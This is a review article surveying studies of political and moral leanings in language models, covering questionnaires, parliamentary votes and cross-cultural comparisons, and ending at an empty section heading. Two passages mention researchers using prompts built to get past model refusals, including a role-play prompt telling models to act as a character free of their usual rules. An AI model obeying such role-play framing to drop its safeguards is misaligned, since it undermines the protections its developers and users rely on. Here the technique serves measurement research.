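# Do the prosocial and progressive leanings of language models persist across models, prompts and cultures?

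## What is being claimed, and how a model's leaning is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since early 2023, researchers have given them questionnaires that political scientists and psychologists wrote for people, and the models' answers have mostly been more tolerant, more egalitarian and further left than those of the general public. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, similarly summarise the literature as repeatedly placing the leading models closer to liberal publics than to the population at large.

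Whether one model or nearly all models have this leaning matters in practice. If one company trained it into one product, the company can retrain the product, and users who dislike its answers can switch to another. If most models lean the same way for shared reasons, the leaning is systemic and switching changes little. Researchers often average results from several models as a precaution, but this cancels out individual models' quirks without removing a leaning they share.

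### Prosocial and progressive

The claim covers both prosocial conduct and progressive opinion. Prosocial conduct means acting for the good of others, for example by giving, helping, trusting or cooperating. Progressive opinion means left-of-centre or socially liberal positions on matters such as redistribution, immigration, gender roles and sexuality. A model can be prosocial without being progressive. For example, a model that is told it has $100 and may give any part of it to a stranger might give $50, but choose the middle option every time it is asked whether the top rate of income tax should go up.

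Among people, prosocial and progressive leanings go together, but loosely. Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, had 991 New Zealanders play eight games for real money, estimated their general tendency to cooperate from their choices, and compared it with their political views. More cooperative players were slightly more supportive of income redistribution (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly more opposed to a flat tax (0.09). Pooling several economic opinions into one score raised the correlation to 0.29, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Cooperation had no significant relation to right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that tracks social conservatism. Other experiments disagree about whether there is any link. Grünhage and Reuter (2021), in *Tell Me Who You Vote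 for*, review several that found none, and attribute this to designs in which players knew something about one another.

So we can't infer a New Zealander's views on tax policy from their generosity, and there is even less reason to assume that the human correlation holds in language models. The claim that models lean prosocial and the claim that they lean progressive therefore need separate evidence.

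### From training to an answer

Developers build a model in two phases, pretraining and post-training, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes for non-specialists. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. The resulting base model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adapts it using human ratings of its answers and a smaller set of human-written examples. Nearly every public chatbot has gone through both phases, and a leaning could arise in either.

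The answer also depends on the prompt, the text that the model receives. Standing instructions go into a system prompt, and the user's message follows. For example, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the instruction to vote for or against in the system prompt and the text of a parliamentary motion in the user's message. A default prompt contains the question and nothing about who is asking or what role the model should play. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Democrat or an average person born and living in Jordan.

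Prompts used to measure a model's default values sometimes still include a persona. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) measured the default values of OpenAI's GPT models with prompts that told each model it was "an average human being", or some synonym of that.

Here, "leaning" means a consistent tilt in one direction in a model's output, relative to a stated reference point. A model can have a leaning in this sense without having convictions. Ye and colleagues similarly use the psychological terms "values" and "attitudes" for regular patterns in a model's output, and leave open what, if anything, underlies them.

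### The instruments

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, one of which is that the rich pay too much tax. The respondent chooses among four degrees of agreement, with no neutral option, and receives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreement moves the respondent right and 20 where it moves the respondent left, so a habit of agreeing would affect the score. Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, instead match a user's answers on current policy with those of parties or candidates.

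Unlike the PCT, the Pew Research Center's opinion polls include the answers of real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built an entirely American benchmark from 15 of these polls, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the responses of 60 groups of respondents. A model assigns a probability to each answer option, so researchers can compare its distribution on a question with the percentages of Democrats, widowed people or Mormons who chose each option.

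To compare countries, most researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in dozens of countries the same questions over several decades. The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries by their answers to ten of these questions. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance of foreigners, gender equality, acceptance of homosexuality). The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues place a model on the map by its answers and measure its straight-line distance to each country.

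Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is the psychologists' counterpart. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) uses its older questionnaire, which covers ten values, including benevolence, tradition and power; a later revision distinguishes 19. The values form a circle with four regions: self-transcendence (concern for others), self-enhancement (power and achievement), openness to change, and conservation. Because some respondents rate everything as important, the recommended scoring, which *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) follows, subtracts each respondent's own average. A high score therefore means that the respondent puts a value ahead of the others, not that they hold it strongly in absolute terms.

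Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into kinds. Grünhage and Reuter describe the original five as harm and fairness, which are about protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity, which are about binding groups together and matter relatively more to conservatives. The newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. This helps in measuring political leaning, because equal shares are a left-wing idea of fairness, while reward according to contribution usually is not.

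Economic games record choices instead of opinions. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. In Claessens and colleagues' trust game, the first player could send 50 points to the second, who received triple that amount and decided how many points to return. In their public goods game, four players contributed to a pot that was doubled and split evenly, so each gained most by contributing nothing while the others contributed. These games are the main evidence on prosocial conduct. However, a language model has nothing to spend the points on, and the personal loss that makes a gift generous is only described in the prompt.

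### Left of what?

Researchers have to compare each of these scores with something, and they use four reference points: the midpoint of the scale, a human population, political parties, and other models.

The midpoint of a test is the easiest reference point to use, but it is the hardest to defend because the test's author chooses where it sits. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), 24 models took 11 political orientation tests. Most of the tests put most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrists. Midpoints also mislead about prosocial values. People in most societies rank caring for those close to them high and dominance low (*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, 2024), so a model that scores above the midpoint on benevolence may be no kinder than the average person.

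Comparing a model with a human population gives a firmer reference point, and can change the conclusion. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) asked ChatGPT thirty times to place itself on a left–right scale from 1 to 11. Its average answer was 4.65, a little left of the centre at 6. They then asked it 16 questions from the European Social Survey and looked up where Europeans who gave matching answers place themselves. On average, those Europeans placed themselves 2.84 points further left than ChatGPT had placed itself. I trust the direction of that result more than its size.

 

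The reason is that the comparison sets ChatGPT's single answer against the average answer of each left–right group. Group averages seldom reach the end of a scale, so a firm answer tends to match only the outermost group. The result also depends on which population the model is compared with. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finland's, at 0.20 units, but far from Jordan's, at 4.10.

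Comparing a model with political parties can make it look both left-wing and centrist. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 66 models and mapped them among 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models sat clearly left of the chamber's centre, but the parties nearest to their average position were two centrist ones, the Green Liberals and the Centre. The closest party also depends on the scoring method. When Barmettler scored agreement question by question, the Social Democrats and Greens generally matched the models best. Results also vary between party systems. Chen and colleagues found that models were close to the progressive parties in Norway, while in the Netherlands they shared the progressive parties' economic positions but were closer to the Christian parties on social questions.

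Comparing a model with other models is the least informative way to judge where it stands in the wider world. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on a version of the PCT scale that runs from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Llama 4 Maverick, at −0.42, was the most right-wing of the six but still left of the midpoint.

### A distance between two groups

To compare a model with a population, a researcher has to turn two sets of percentages into one number. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many steps, to turn it into the other. They use it because answer options have an order, which a count of mismatches would ignore. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all".

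Take an invented question with four options, from A (the most liberal) to D. Democrats answer 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, Republicans 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the model 70, 20, 5 and 5. The calculation adds up the shares from left to right and compares the running totals:

| | A | A–B | A–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Democrats | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Republicans | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
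| Gap, model to Democrats | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, model to Republicans | 60 | 60 | 35 | 0 |

The gaps to the Democrats sum to 30 percentage points, or 0.30. Dividing by 3, the largest number of steps an answer can move, gives 0.10. The gaps to the Republicans sum to 1.55, which gives 0.52 after the same division. A result of 0 would mean identical answers, and 1 would mean that one side's answers were all at one end of the scale and the other side's were all at the opposite end.

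The distance to Democrats alone does not show which side of them a model is on. A second model that answered 30, 40, 25 and 5 per cent would also be 0.10 from the Democrats, but on the Republican side, 0.32 from the Republicans. The two parties are 0.42 apart, so the first model, at 0.52 from the Republicans, is further from them than the Democrats are. Törnberg and Schimmel recover a direction by counting the questions on which a model is nearer to Democrats than to Republicans, but a model that was only slightly nearer on every question would score 100 per cent.

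### Where the claim came from

Barmettler traces the first finding of a left-of-centre lean to a 2022 study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The claim became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about two months, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, had tested ChatGPT on 630 political statements from the PCT and from German and Dutch voting advice applications. Its answers agreed most with the Greens in both countries. It looked less liberal when compared with the Dutch parties than with the German ones, which the researchers attribute to the stronger liberal tradition in Dutch politics.

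Other PCT results soon followed. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists Hartmann and colleagues' result as about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis. It also lists two results from February 2023 as about −5 on both axes, but these are the same scores, which a student thesis reused from a published paper. A team at TU Dortmund ran the test repeatedly and got a result in the left-libertarian quadrant every time. All of these results came from one company's models.

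In March 2023 Santurkar and colleagues extended the testing to nine models from two companies and found less consistent results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through post-training, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. The company's small base model ada tilted slightly the other way, scoring 0.798 with liberals and 0.810 with conservatives. The claim that models lean prosocial comes separately from personality research, where *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) includes the words "highlighted prosociality" in its subtitle. Later studies covered dozens of models, and the systems behind the original claim are now several generations old.

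### Direction, size and ranking

A claim that a leaning persists can mean that its direction stays the same, that its size does, or that the same models remain the furthest left. For example, three models might score −1.2, −0.9 and −0.5 in English and −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 in another language. All three lean left in both languages, but the average leaning has shrunk by more than half and the order has reversed. The direction matters to someone worried that chatbots in general push one way, while someone choosing the least partisan model would look at the ranking.

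In early data from ChatGPT, the direction of the model's leaning stayed the same across runs, but its size varied. Hartmann and colleagues ran the German statements six times: once as the main test, once as an exact repeat, and four times with changes such as reversed order or more formal wording. ChatGPT agreed more with the Greens than with the Conservatives in every run. The gap was 17 percentage points in the main run, 9 in the exact repeat and 30 with the more formal wording.

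Psychologists call it rank-order stability when a ranking persists. Kovač and colleagues give the example of whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does; here the comparison is between two models. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of persistence for a tendency towards kinder and more socially approved answers. Translating the questions into Chinese changed the size of the tendency in the three models retested, but not its direction. The rankings of models on three large surveys correlated at between 0.54 and 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model's rank on one survey is therefore a fair guide to its rank on another, though models ranked close together could easily swap places.

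## Political questionnaires given to many models

The early results on ChatGPT could have reflected one company's choices, so researchers gave the same questions to models from many companies, mostly with default prompts, and counted how many leaned left.

### The first large comparisons

David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models between December 2023 and January 2024 for *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 tests. Rozado put a randomly chosen neutral phrase before and after every question so that the results would not depend on a single wording. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to one of the test's permitted answers. In a sample of 119 replies, its matches agreed with Rozado's own reading 93 per cent of the time.

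On the PCT, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The standard deviation between models was about 1.7 points on each axis, so both averages were more than two standard deviations from the midpoint, in the left-wing and libertarian directions. A chat model's results varied little across its ten attempts, with a spread that was typically about 7 per cent of its score. The evidence for a libertarian leaning was weaker than the evidence for a left-wing one, because on another test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the models leaned left economically and culturally but had no significant leaning between authority and liberty.

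About 11 per cent of replies contained no usable answer. For GPT-4 the figure was 33 per cent, mostly because of replies that it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated such questions up to ten times, so GPT-4's score includes answers it gave only after repeated prompting, and a user who asked once would often have got no answer. Rozado also tested five base models, which scored close to the centre, but calls this result inconclusive because so many of their replies were incoherent.

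*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested 18 chat models on the 2024 US presidential election, asking each to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times with a prompt designed to get past refusals. All but two chose Biden every time. A forced choice between two candidates is a poor measure of how far left a model is, because a centrist who slightly prefers Biden would also choose him every time.

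*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reports that the study's first version found that 76 per cent of the models preferred the Democrat in the presidential race. The current version combines that question with others on immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. Each model's score is the share of Democratic answers minus the share of Republican ones, shrunk towards zero if its answers are inconsistent. For example, a model with eight Democratic answers and two Republican ones scores 0.6 before shrinking and about 0.33 after.

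Of the 41 models with usable answers, 10 scored above 0.4, 19 scored between 0 and 0.4, and 12 scored below 0. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored lowest, at −0.39, while Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM2.5-20B both reached the maximum of 1. The 12 models with negative scores are the largest group of exceptions in any of these comparisons. Shrinking the scores can't explain why these are negative, since it never changes a score's sign.

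However, the models answered only 66 per cent of the questions on average. When a model refused, the researchers used a second prompt that told it to play a character free of its usual rules. They report that most models answered similarly under both prompts, but some of the scores mix default answers with role-played ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons have found fewer exceptions. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran three questionnaires ten times each on 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They report that 96.3 per cent of the models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant of the PCT and none in either right-hand quadrant. Lucau and Voicu describe a 2025 test by the company Promptfoo with 2,500 political statements, in which every model scored left of centre and Claude Opus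 4 came closest to neutral. All six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's baseline were also left of the midpoint.

Sakhawat and colleagues also found that differences between models explained over 90 per cent of the variation in scores on most axes. Each model's position is therefore stable from one run to the next, and the models differ reliably from one another within the quadrant they share.

SapplyValues, one of the other two tests, scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. In their comparison across models, the PCT's social axis had almost no correlation with the authority scale (0.05) but a fairly strong one with the progressivism scale (−0.64, meaning that more libertarian models tended to be more progressive). A model that scores as libertarian on the PCT is therefore probably progressive about culture, but may not particularly object to a powerful state.

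*The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) placed models in the same quadrant using a different scoring method. The PCT's makers do not publish their scoring, so the researchers themselves labelled each statement as left or right, and as libertarian or authoritarian. For right-wing statements, they took the share a model agreed with minus the share it disagreed with. They did the same for left-wing statements, subtracted that result from the first, and halved the difference. They scored the libertarian–authoritarian axis the same way. Scores run from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian). A model that agreed with everything would score 0, so this method cancels out a habit of agreeing.

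All eight models scored below zero on both axes:

| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | −0.917 | −0.814 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.917 | −0.767 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.917 | −0.612 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.825 | −0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.808 | −0.434 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | −0.700 | −0.254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.617 | −0.599 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | −0.567 | −0.394 |

These numbers may overstate how extreme the models are, because the models could only agree or disagree. A model that mildly prefers the left-wing side of every question would score the same as a committed socialist. The two DeepSeek models are at opposite ends of the economic range, so models from one company can differ as much as models from rival companies.

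The study mainly aimed to compare explicit and implicit stereotypes. To measure explicit stereotypes, the researchers named a group in an English prompt, such as by telling the model to answer as a Czech-speaking person. To measure implicit ones, they translated the questionnaire itself into Czech. In both cases, they measured the stereotype as the distance between the new score and the model's baseline.

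Changing the language usually had the larger effect. The Czech-speaking persona moved GPT-4.1 mini 0.26 to the right on the economic axis, while the Czech questionnaire moved it 0.49, which still left it at about −0.33, well left of the midpoint. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite crossed the midpoint in Czech, but only on the social axis. The word "implicit" suggests that a model associates a language with its speakers' politics, but translation can also change how strongly a statement reads, and people checked only some of the translated statements.

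The direction of the leaning is much better established than what explains how strong it is, and studies disagree about which models lean furthest. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties on the Wahl-O-Mat and found that larger models leaned furthest towards left-wing parties, but Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of model size. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which only their developers can run, were more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download. Barmettler found no such difference among 66 models.

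### Repeated testing, and Grok

Published studies become outdated quickly because companies replace their models every few months. Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs TrackingAI, a website that puts the PCT's statements to leading chatbots every day. The prompt lists the four degrees of agreement and invites a short justification. If a chatbot refuses ten times, Lott uses its most recent valid answer, so the score of a model that has stopped answering can be out of date.

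In 2023 Lott reported that every major chatbot was economically left-wing and fairly libertarian. A reader's comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes later results, apparently from Lott's site. According to the comment, every model scored left on both axes except one unspecified release of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. GPT-5.6 was the furthest left at the time, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. A forum comment is weak evidence for the models' exact positions.

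Grok also differs from other models in other tests, though less sharply. Rozado, in *New results of state of the art LLMs*, found Grok-3 closer to the centre than other recent models, which still leaned left. A *New York Times* test, summarised in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), found that by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on writing tasks and found that Grok's positions on Swedish political issues differed most from the others'. But Grok 4 was on the left in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, and it was one of eight models whose open-ended answers were all left-libertarian in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026).

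### Voting beside real parties

Most of the scores so far depend on a midpoint that a test's author chose. Parliamentary votes avoid this problem. Politicians wrote the motions for their own purposes, researchers can include every motion from a given period, and each party's votes are on record. Researchers can then describe a model's position by how often it votes with each party, for example more often with the Norwegian Socialist Left than with the Conservatives.

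Chen and colleagues collected the votes of 15 parties on 2,701 motions in the Netherlands (2022 to 2024), 9 parties on 10,584 motions in Norway (2018 to 2024) and 10 parties on 2,480 motions in Spain (2016 to 2025). They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action and cut the preamble, which often argues for it. Eight general models, most of them small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), voted for or against each motion. On the Spanish motions, they could also abstain. NorskGPT, built for Norwegian, voted on the Norwegian motions, and Aguila-7B voted on the Spanish ones.

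In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties. They agreed least with right-wing parties, namely the Party for Freedom and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. The two national models showed the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues also compared the language models with political parties, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In that survey, political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on an economic left–right scale and on a cultural scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. The language models came out more moderate than the agreement figures suggest. In the Netherlands, they scored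 about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where progressive parties score 1 to 2. In Spain, they fell between the moderate left and the centre. The researchers describe the language models as culturally liberal-progressive in all three countries, but the Dutch scores do not fit that description.

The gap may be partly because a model that votes yes on nearly everything will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. In many parliaments those are opposition parties, which lose little by asking the government to do more. Votes reflect coalition deals as well as convictions, so a party's voting record is an imperfect guide to its ideology.

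Chen and colleagues' test of party labels avoids both problems. They told the models that a motion came from a particular party, repeated this for every party in the parliament, and compared each vote with the model's vote on the same motion without a label. For example, a model that supports 60 of 100 unlabelled motions, but only 50 when the same motions are labelled with a party's name, scores −10 for that party.

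Support fell most clearly and consistently under the labels of right-wing conservative and far-right parties in all three countries, and GPT-4o mini's drops were especially large. The text of the motion stayed the same, so its content can't explain the drop. Increases under left-wing labels were smaller and less regular. Llama 2 7B was an exception, becoming more supportive under most labels, and so was Mistral-7B, which became less supportive under the labels of nearly every Norwegian party, left or right.

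Barmettler's second experiment also used real decisions, but the models voted near the political centre. Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, after reading the summary from the government's booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time, which left eight. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the further left a party was, the more these models had agreed with it. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with the Centre party and the centre-right Liberals than with other parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and agreement with the Liberals by only 6. Part of the fall comes from replacing a four-point answer scale with yes or no, but that change alone would not favour the centre.

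Two of the eight models voted no on most of the 48 proposals, Grok 4.20 on 45 and Mistral Large on 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. This looks like an aversion to change, which a left–right scale can't represent. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 47 of the 48. The referendums had already taken place, so it may have learned some of the results in training. If so, its votes would resemble those of any party that is usually on the winning side, whatever its own leaning.

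Among the eight models in the Swiss study, those further left on Smartvote were no more likely to side with the left on the referendums, so a left-wing questionnaire score is a poor guide to a model's vote on a specific law. This doesn't overturn the parliamentary result, because the two studies covered different models, countries and kinds of decision, and Barmettler's models were much newer.

### Does the leaning only follow the evidence?

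Some answers that count as left-wing may simply be correct. If nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and one party's voters doubt it, an accurate model will look partisan. The LessWrong post makes this argument about climate change, vaccines and tariffs, but presents it as only a partial explanation of the leaning.

A related problem is that some "right-wing" answers have little support on the right. The post reruns a *Washington Post* test that included a question about using the US military to conquer territory for resources. The author then kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the answer assigned to their side. This cut the share of GPT-5.5's replies that gave only left-wing arguments from 34 to 16 per cent.

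The usual reply is that models also lean left on questions that evidence can't settle. For example, the PCT statement that the businessperson and the manufacturer are more important than the writer and the artist is a judgement of worth. But a total score can't show how much of a leaning comes from statements like this. The overall results from Rozado, Löhr and colleagues, Sakhawat and colleagues, and Lott all mix factual and moral questions, as do parliamentary votes. Distinguishing the two requires scoring them separately or checking the models' answers against known facts.

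Peng and colleagues' partisan score leaves out climate change and misinformation, which they measured separately, so agreement with climate scientists can't have produced its leftward tilt. The models' answers also didn't reliably match expert opinion. Their average concern about climate change was 3.15 out of 5, and their average accuracy on political misinformation was 2.75 out of 5. Still, the models furthest left on the partisan questions most often fell in the group that was best at spotting misinformation, which gives some support to the objection that left-leaning answers reflect factual accuracy.

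Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested the objection more directly. They trained reward models, which score candidate answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns to produce the higher-scoring ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements, such as school science questions, after removing the little political content they found. Each model scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection.

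So training for truth alone can produce a left-wing leaning, as the objection predicts, but the pattern across topics fits the objection less well. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. Their leaning was not significantly stronger on climate change than on the comparison topic, and right-wing statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause, and caution that their models may have learned quirks of the data instead of truth.

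In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the settings of published economic studies and asked which way an effect went, for instance whether a higher minimum wage reduced hiring. In 878 cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, and the published finding matched one side. If the models' leaning only followed the evidence, they should have been about equally accurate whichever side was right. They were right 70.3 per cent of the time when the finding favoured intervention and 59.8 per cent when it favoured markets. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the gap only slightly, from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

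The models' greater accuracy on findings that favoured intervention is the best evidence that their leaning goes beyond the facts, but guessing could account for some of the gap. In the sample, 57.7 per cent of findings favoured intervention, and the models predicted that side 59.5 per cent of the time. A model that picks the more common result when unsure will be more accurate on findings that favour intervention, even if it has no ideological leaning. The gap varied by field, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade. Three of the 20 models showed no advantage for intervention, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured markets.

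## Models built in different countries

American companies built many of the models that lean left on political questionnaires, so the leaning could be American in origin. Barmettler's 66 models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, and a model's country did not predict its position among the Swiss parliamentarians, which is some evidence against an American origin. However, the questions were in German and about Swiss policy, and a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to steer a model's answers about a Swiss minimum wage.

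Chinese developers have reasons to steer their models toward different answers, because government rules from 2023 require the models to embed socialist values. If Chinese models still answer moral questions much as American models do, American companies' choices can't fully explain those answers.

### Ten Chinese and ten American models

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten American models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama) and ten Chinese models (including DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi). In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. The second consisted of 19 WVS items, in which respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. The researchers compared the models' answers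 with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the first questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the second.

Each model answered in English and in Chinese, and with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona. The researchers ran each of these six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers.

They then measured how similar each model's answers were to each person's. As in the scoring of Schwartz's questionnaire, they first subtracted each respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's ratings. They then divided the results by the spread of that respondent's ratings. They compared the model's adjusted ratings with the person's using cosine similarity, which here equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers. A value of 1 means the same pattern of answers, 0 means unrelated patterns, and −1 means opposite ones.

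Take an invented example with three items:

| | Divorce | Homosexuality | Death penalty | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Person A | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Person B | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Subtracting the averages leaves the model with 2, 2 and −4, and Person A with 1, 1 and −2. These arrows point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Person B is left with 0, −3 and 3, which gives a cosine of −0.87 with the model. Dividing by the spread changes an arrow's length but not its direction.

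On the moral foundations questionnaire, all 20 models were closer to the American participants than to the Chinese ones. Every model that gave a full set of answers to the WVS items was also closer to the Americans on those items. The models' average similarity to Chinese participants there was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only slightly larger for American models (about 0.315) than for Chinese ones (about 0.285). On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, and Haslett and colleagues found no sign that a model's origin affected it.

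The researchers compared each population with the answers that models gave in its own language. This favoured the Chinese participants in one respect, but the gap remained even when the models answered in Chinese.

The main WVS result excludes Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5, because each refused at least one item, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. That left seven American and eight Chinese models. More models completed the set when given a persona, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 still didn't. Models may be most likely to refuse the questions that divide the two populations, so the excluded models could differ from the rest.

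The WVS result is still the stronger of the two, because the moral foundations questionnaire distinguishes poorly between the two populations. The average Chinese answers to the questionnaire were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. On the WVS items, the average Chinese answers were closer to those of Chinese individuals, as expected. Haslett and colleagues checked whether the questionnaire's weakness could explain their result on it, and found that each of the 20 models tilted towards Americans substantially more than the average Chinese answers did.

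Chinese prompts and personas moved the models slightly towards the Chinese participants. On the WVS items, answers in a population's own language were 0.042 more similar to that population than answers in the other language, and a persona of the matching nationality added 0.038. On the moral foundations questionnaire, these effects were 0.017 and 0.014. When the model came from the same country as the population, similarity rose by only 0.008 on the WVS items and 0.004 on the questionnaire, so the language of the question mattered four to five times as much as where the company was based.

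### Resembling Americans and being progressive

A model that resembles Americans more than Chinese people isn't necessarily progressive. The American participants included both conservatives and liberals, and neither the cosine nor the Wasserstein distance shows the direction in which a model differs from people. In the invented example, the model is much more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than Person A, yet their cosine similarity is perfect.

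The study also used only two populations for comparison. A model with broadly Nordic values, like GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' study, would probably also be closer to the United States than to China, without being especially American.

The individual items show more about what the models and the Americans have in common. Haslett and colleagues removed one WVS item at a time and recalculated the gap between the two nationalities, which was 0.278 in this analysis. If the gap shrank, the item had been contributing to it. Six items had this effect:

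| Item removed | Fall in the gap | How Americans and models rated it, compared with Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | More justifiable |
| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | Less justifiable |
| Casual sex | 0.019 | More justifiable |
| Taking government benefits illicitly | 0.018 | Less justifiable |
| Abortion | 0.008 | More justifiable |
| Divorce | 0.007 | More justifiable |

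These answers are socially liberal, except for disapproval of benefit fraud, which is not clearly left-wing or right-wing. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only American models lean socially liberal.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, the models' similarity to Americans came from their answers about care, meaning concern about harm to others. Only removing the statements about care narrowed the gap, by 0.056 out of 0.175. Americans and models both rated care above every other foundation, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Removing the statements about loyalty or authority widened the gap, so the models' answers on those subjects kept them closer to the Chinese participants. Equality, the foundation most closely tied to left-wing politics, did not help explain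 the gap.

Care is a prosocial concern that people across the political spectrum share, so the moral foundations result is mainly evidence that both countries' models lean prosocial. The WVS result is mainly evidence of a progressive leaning.

### Dilemmas and basic values

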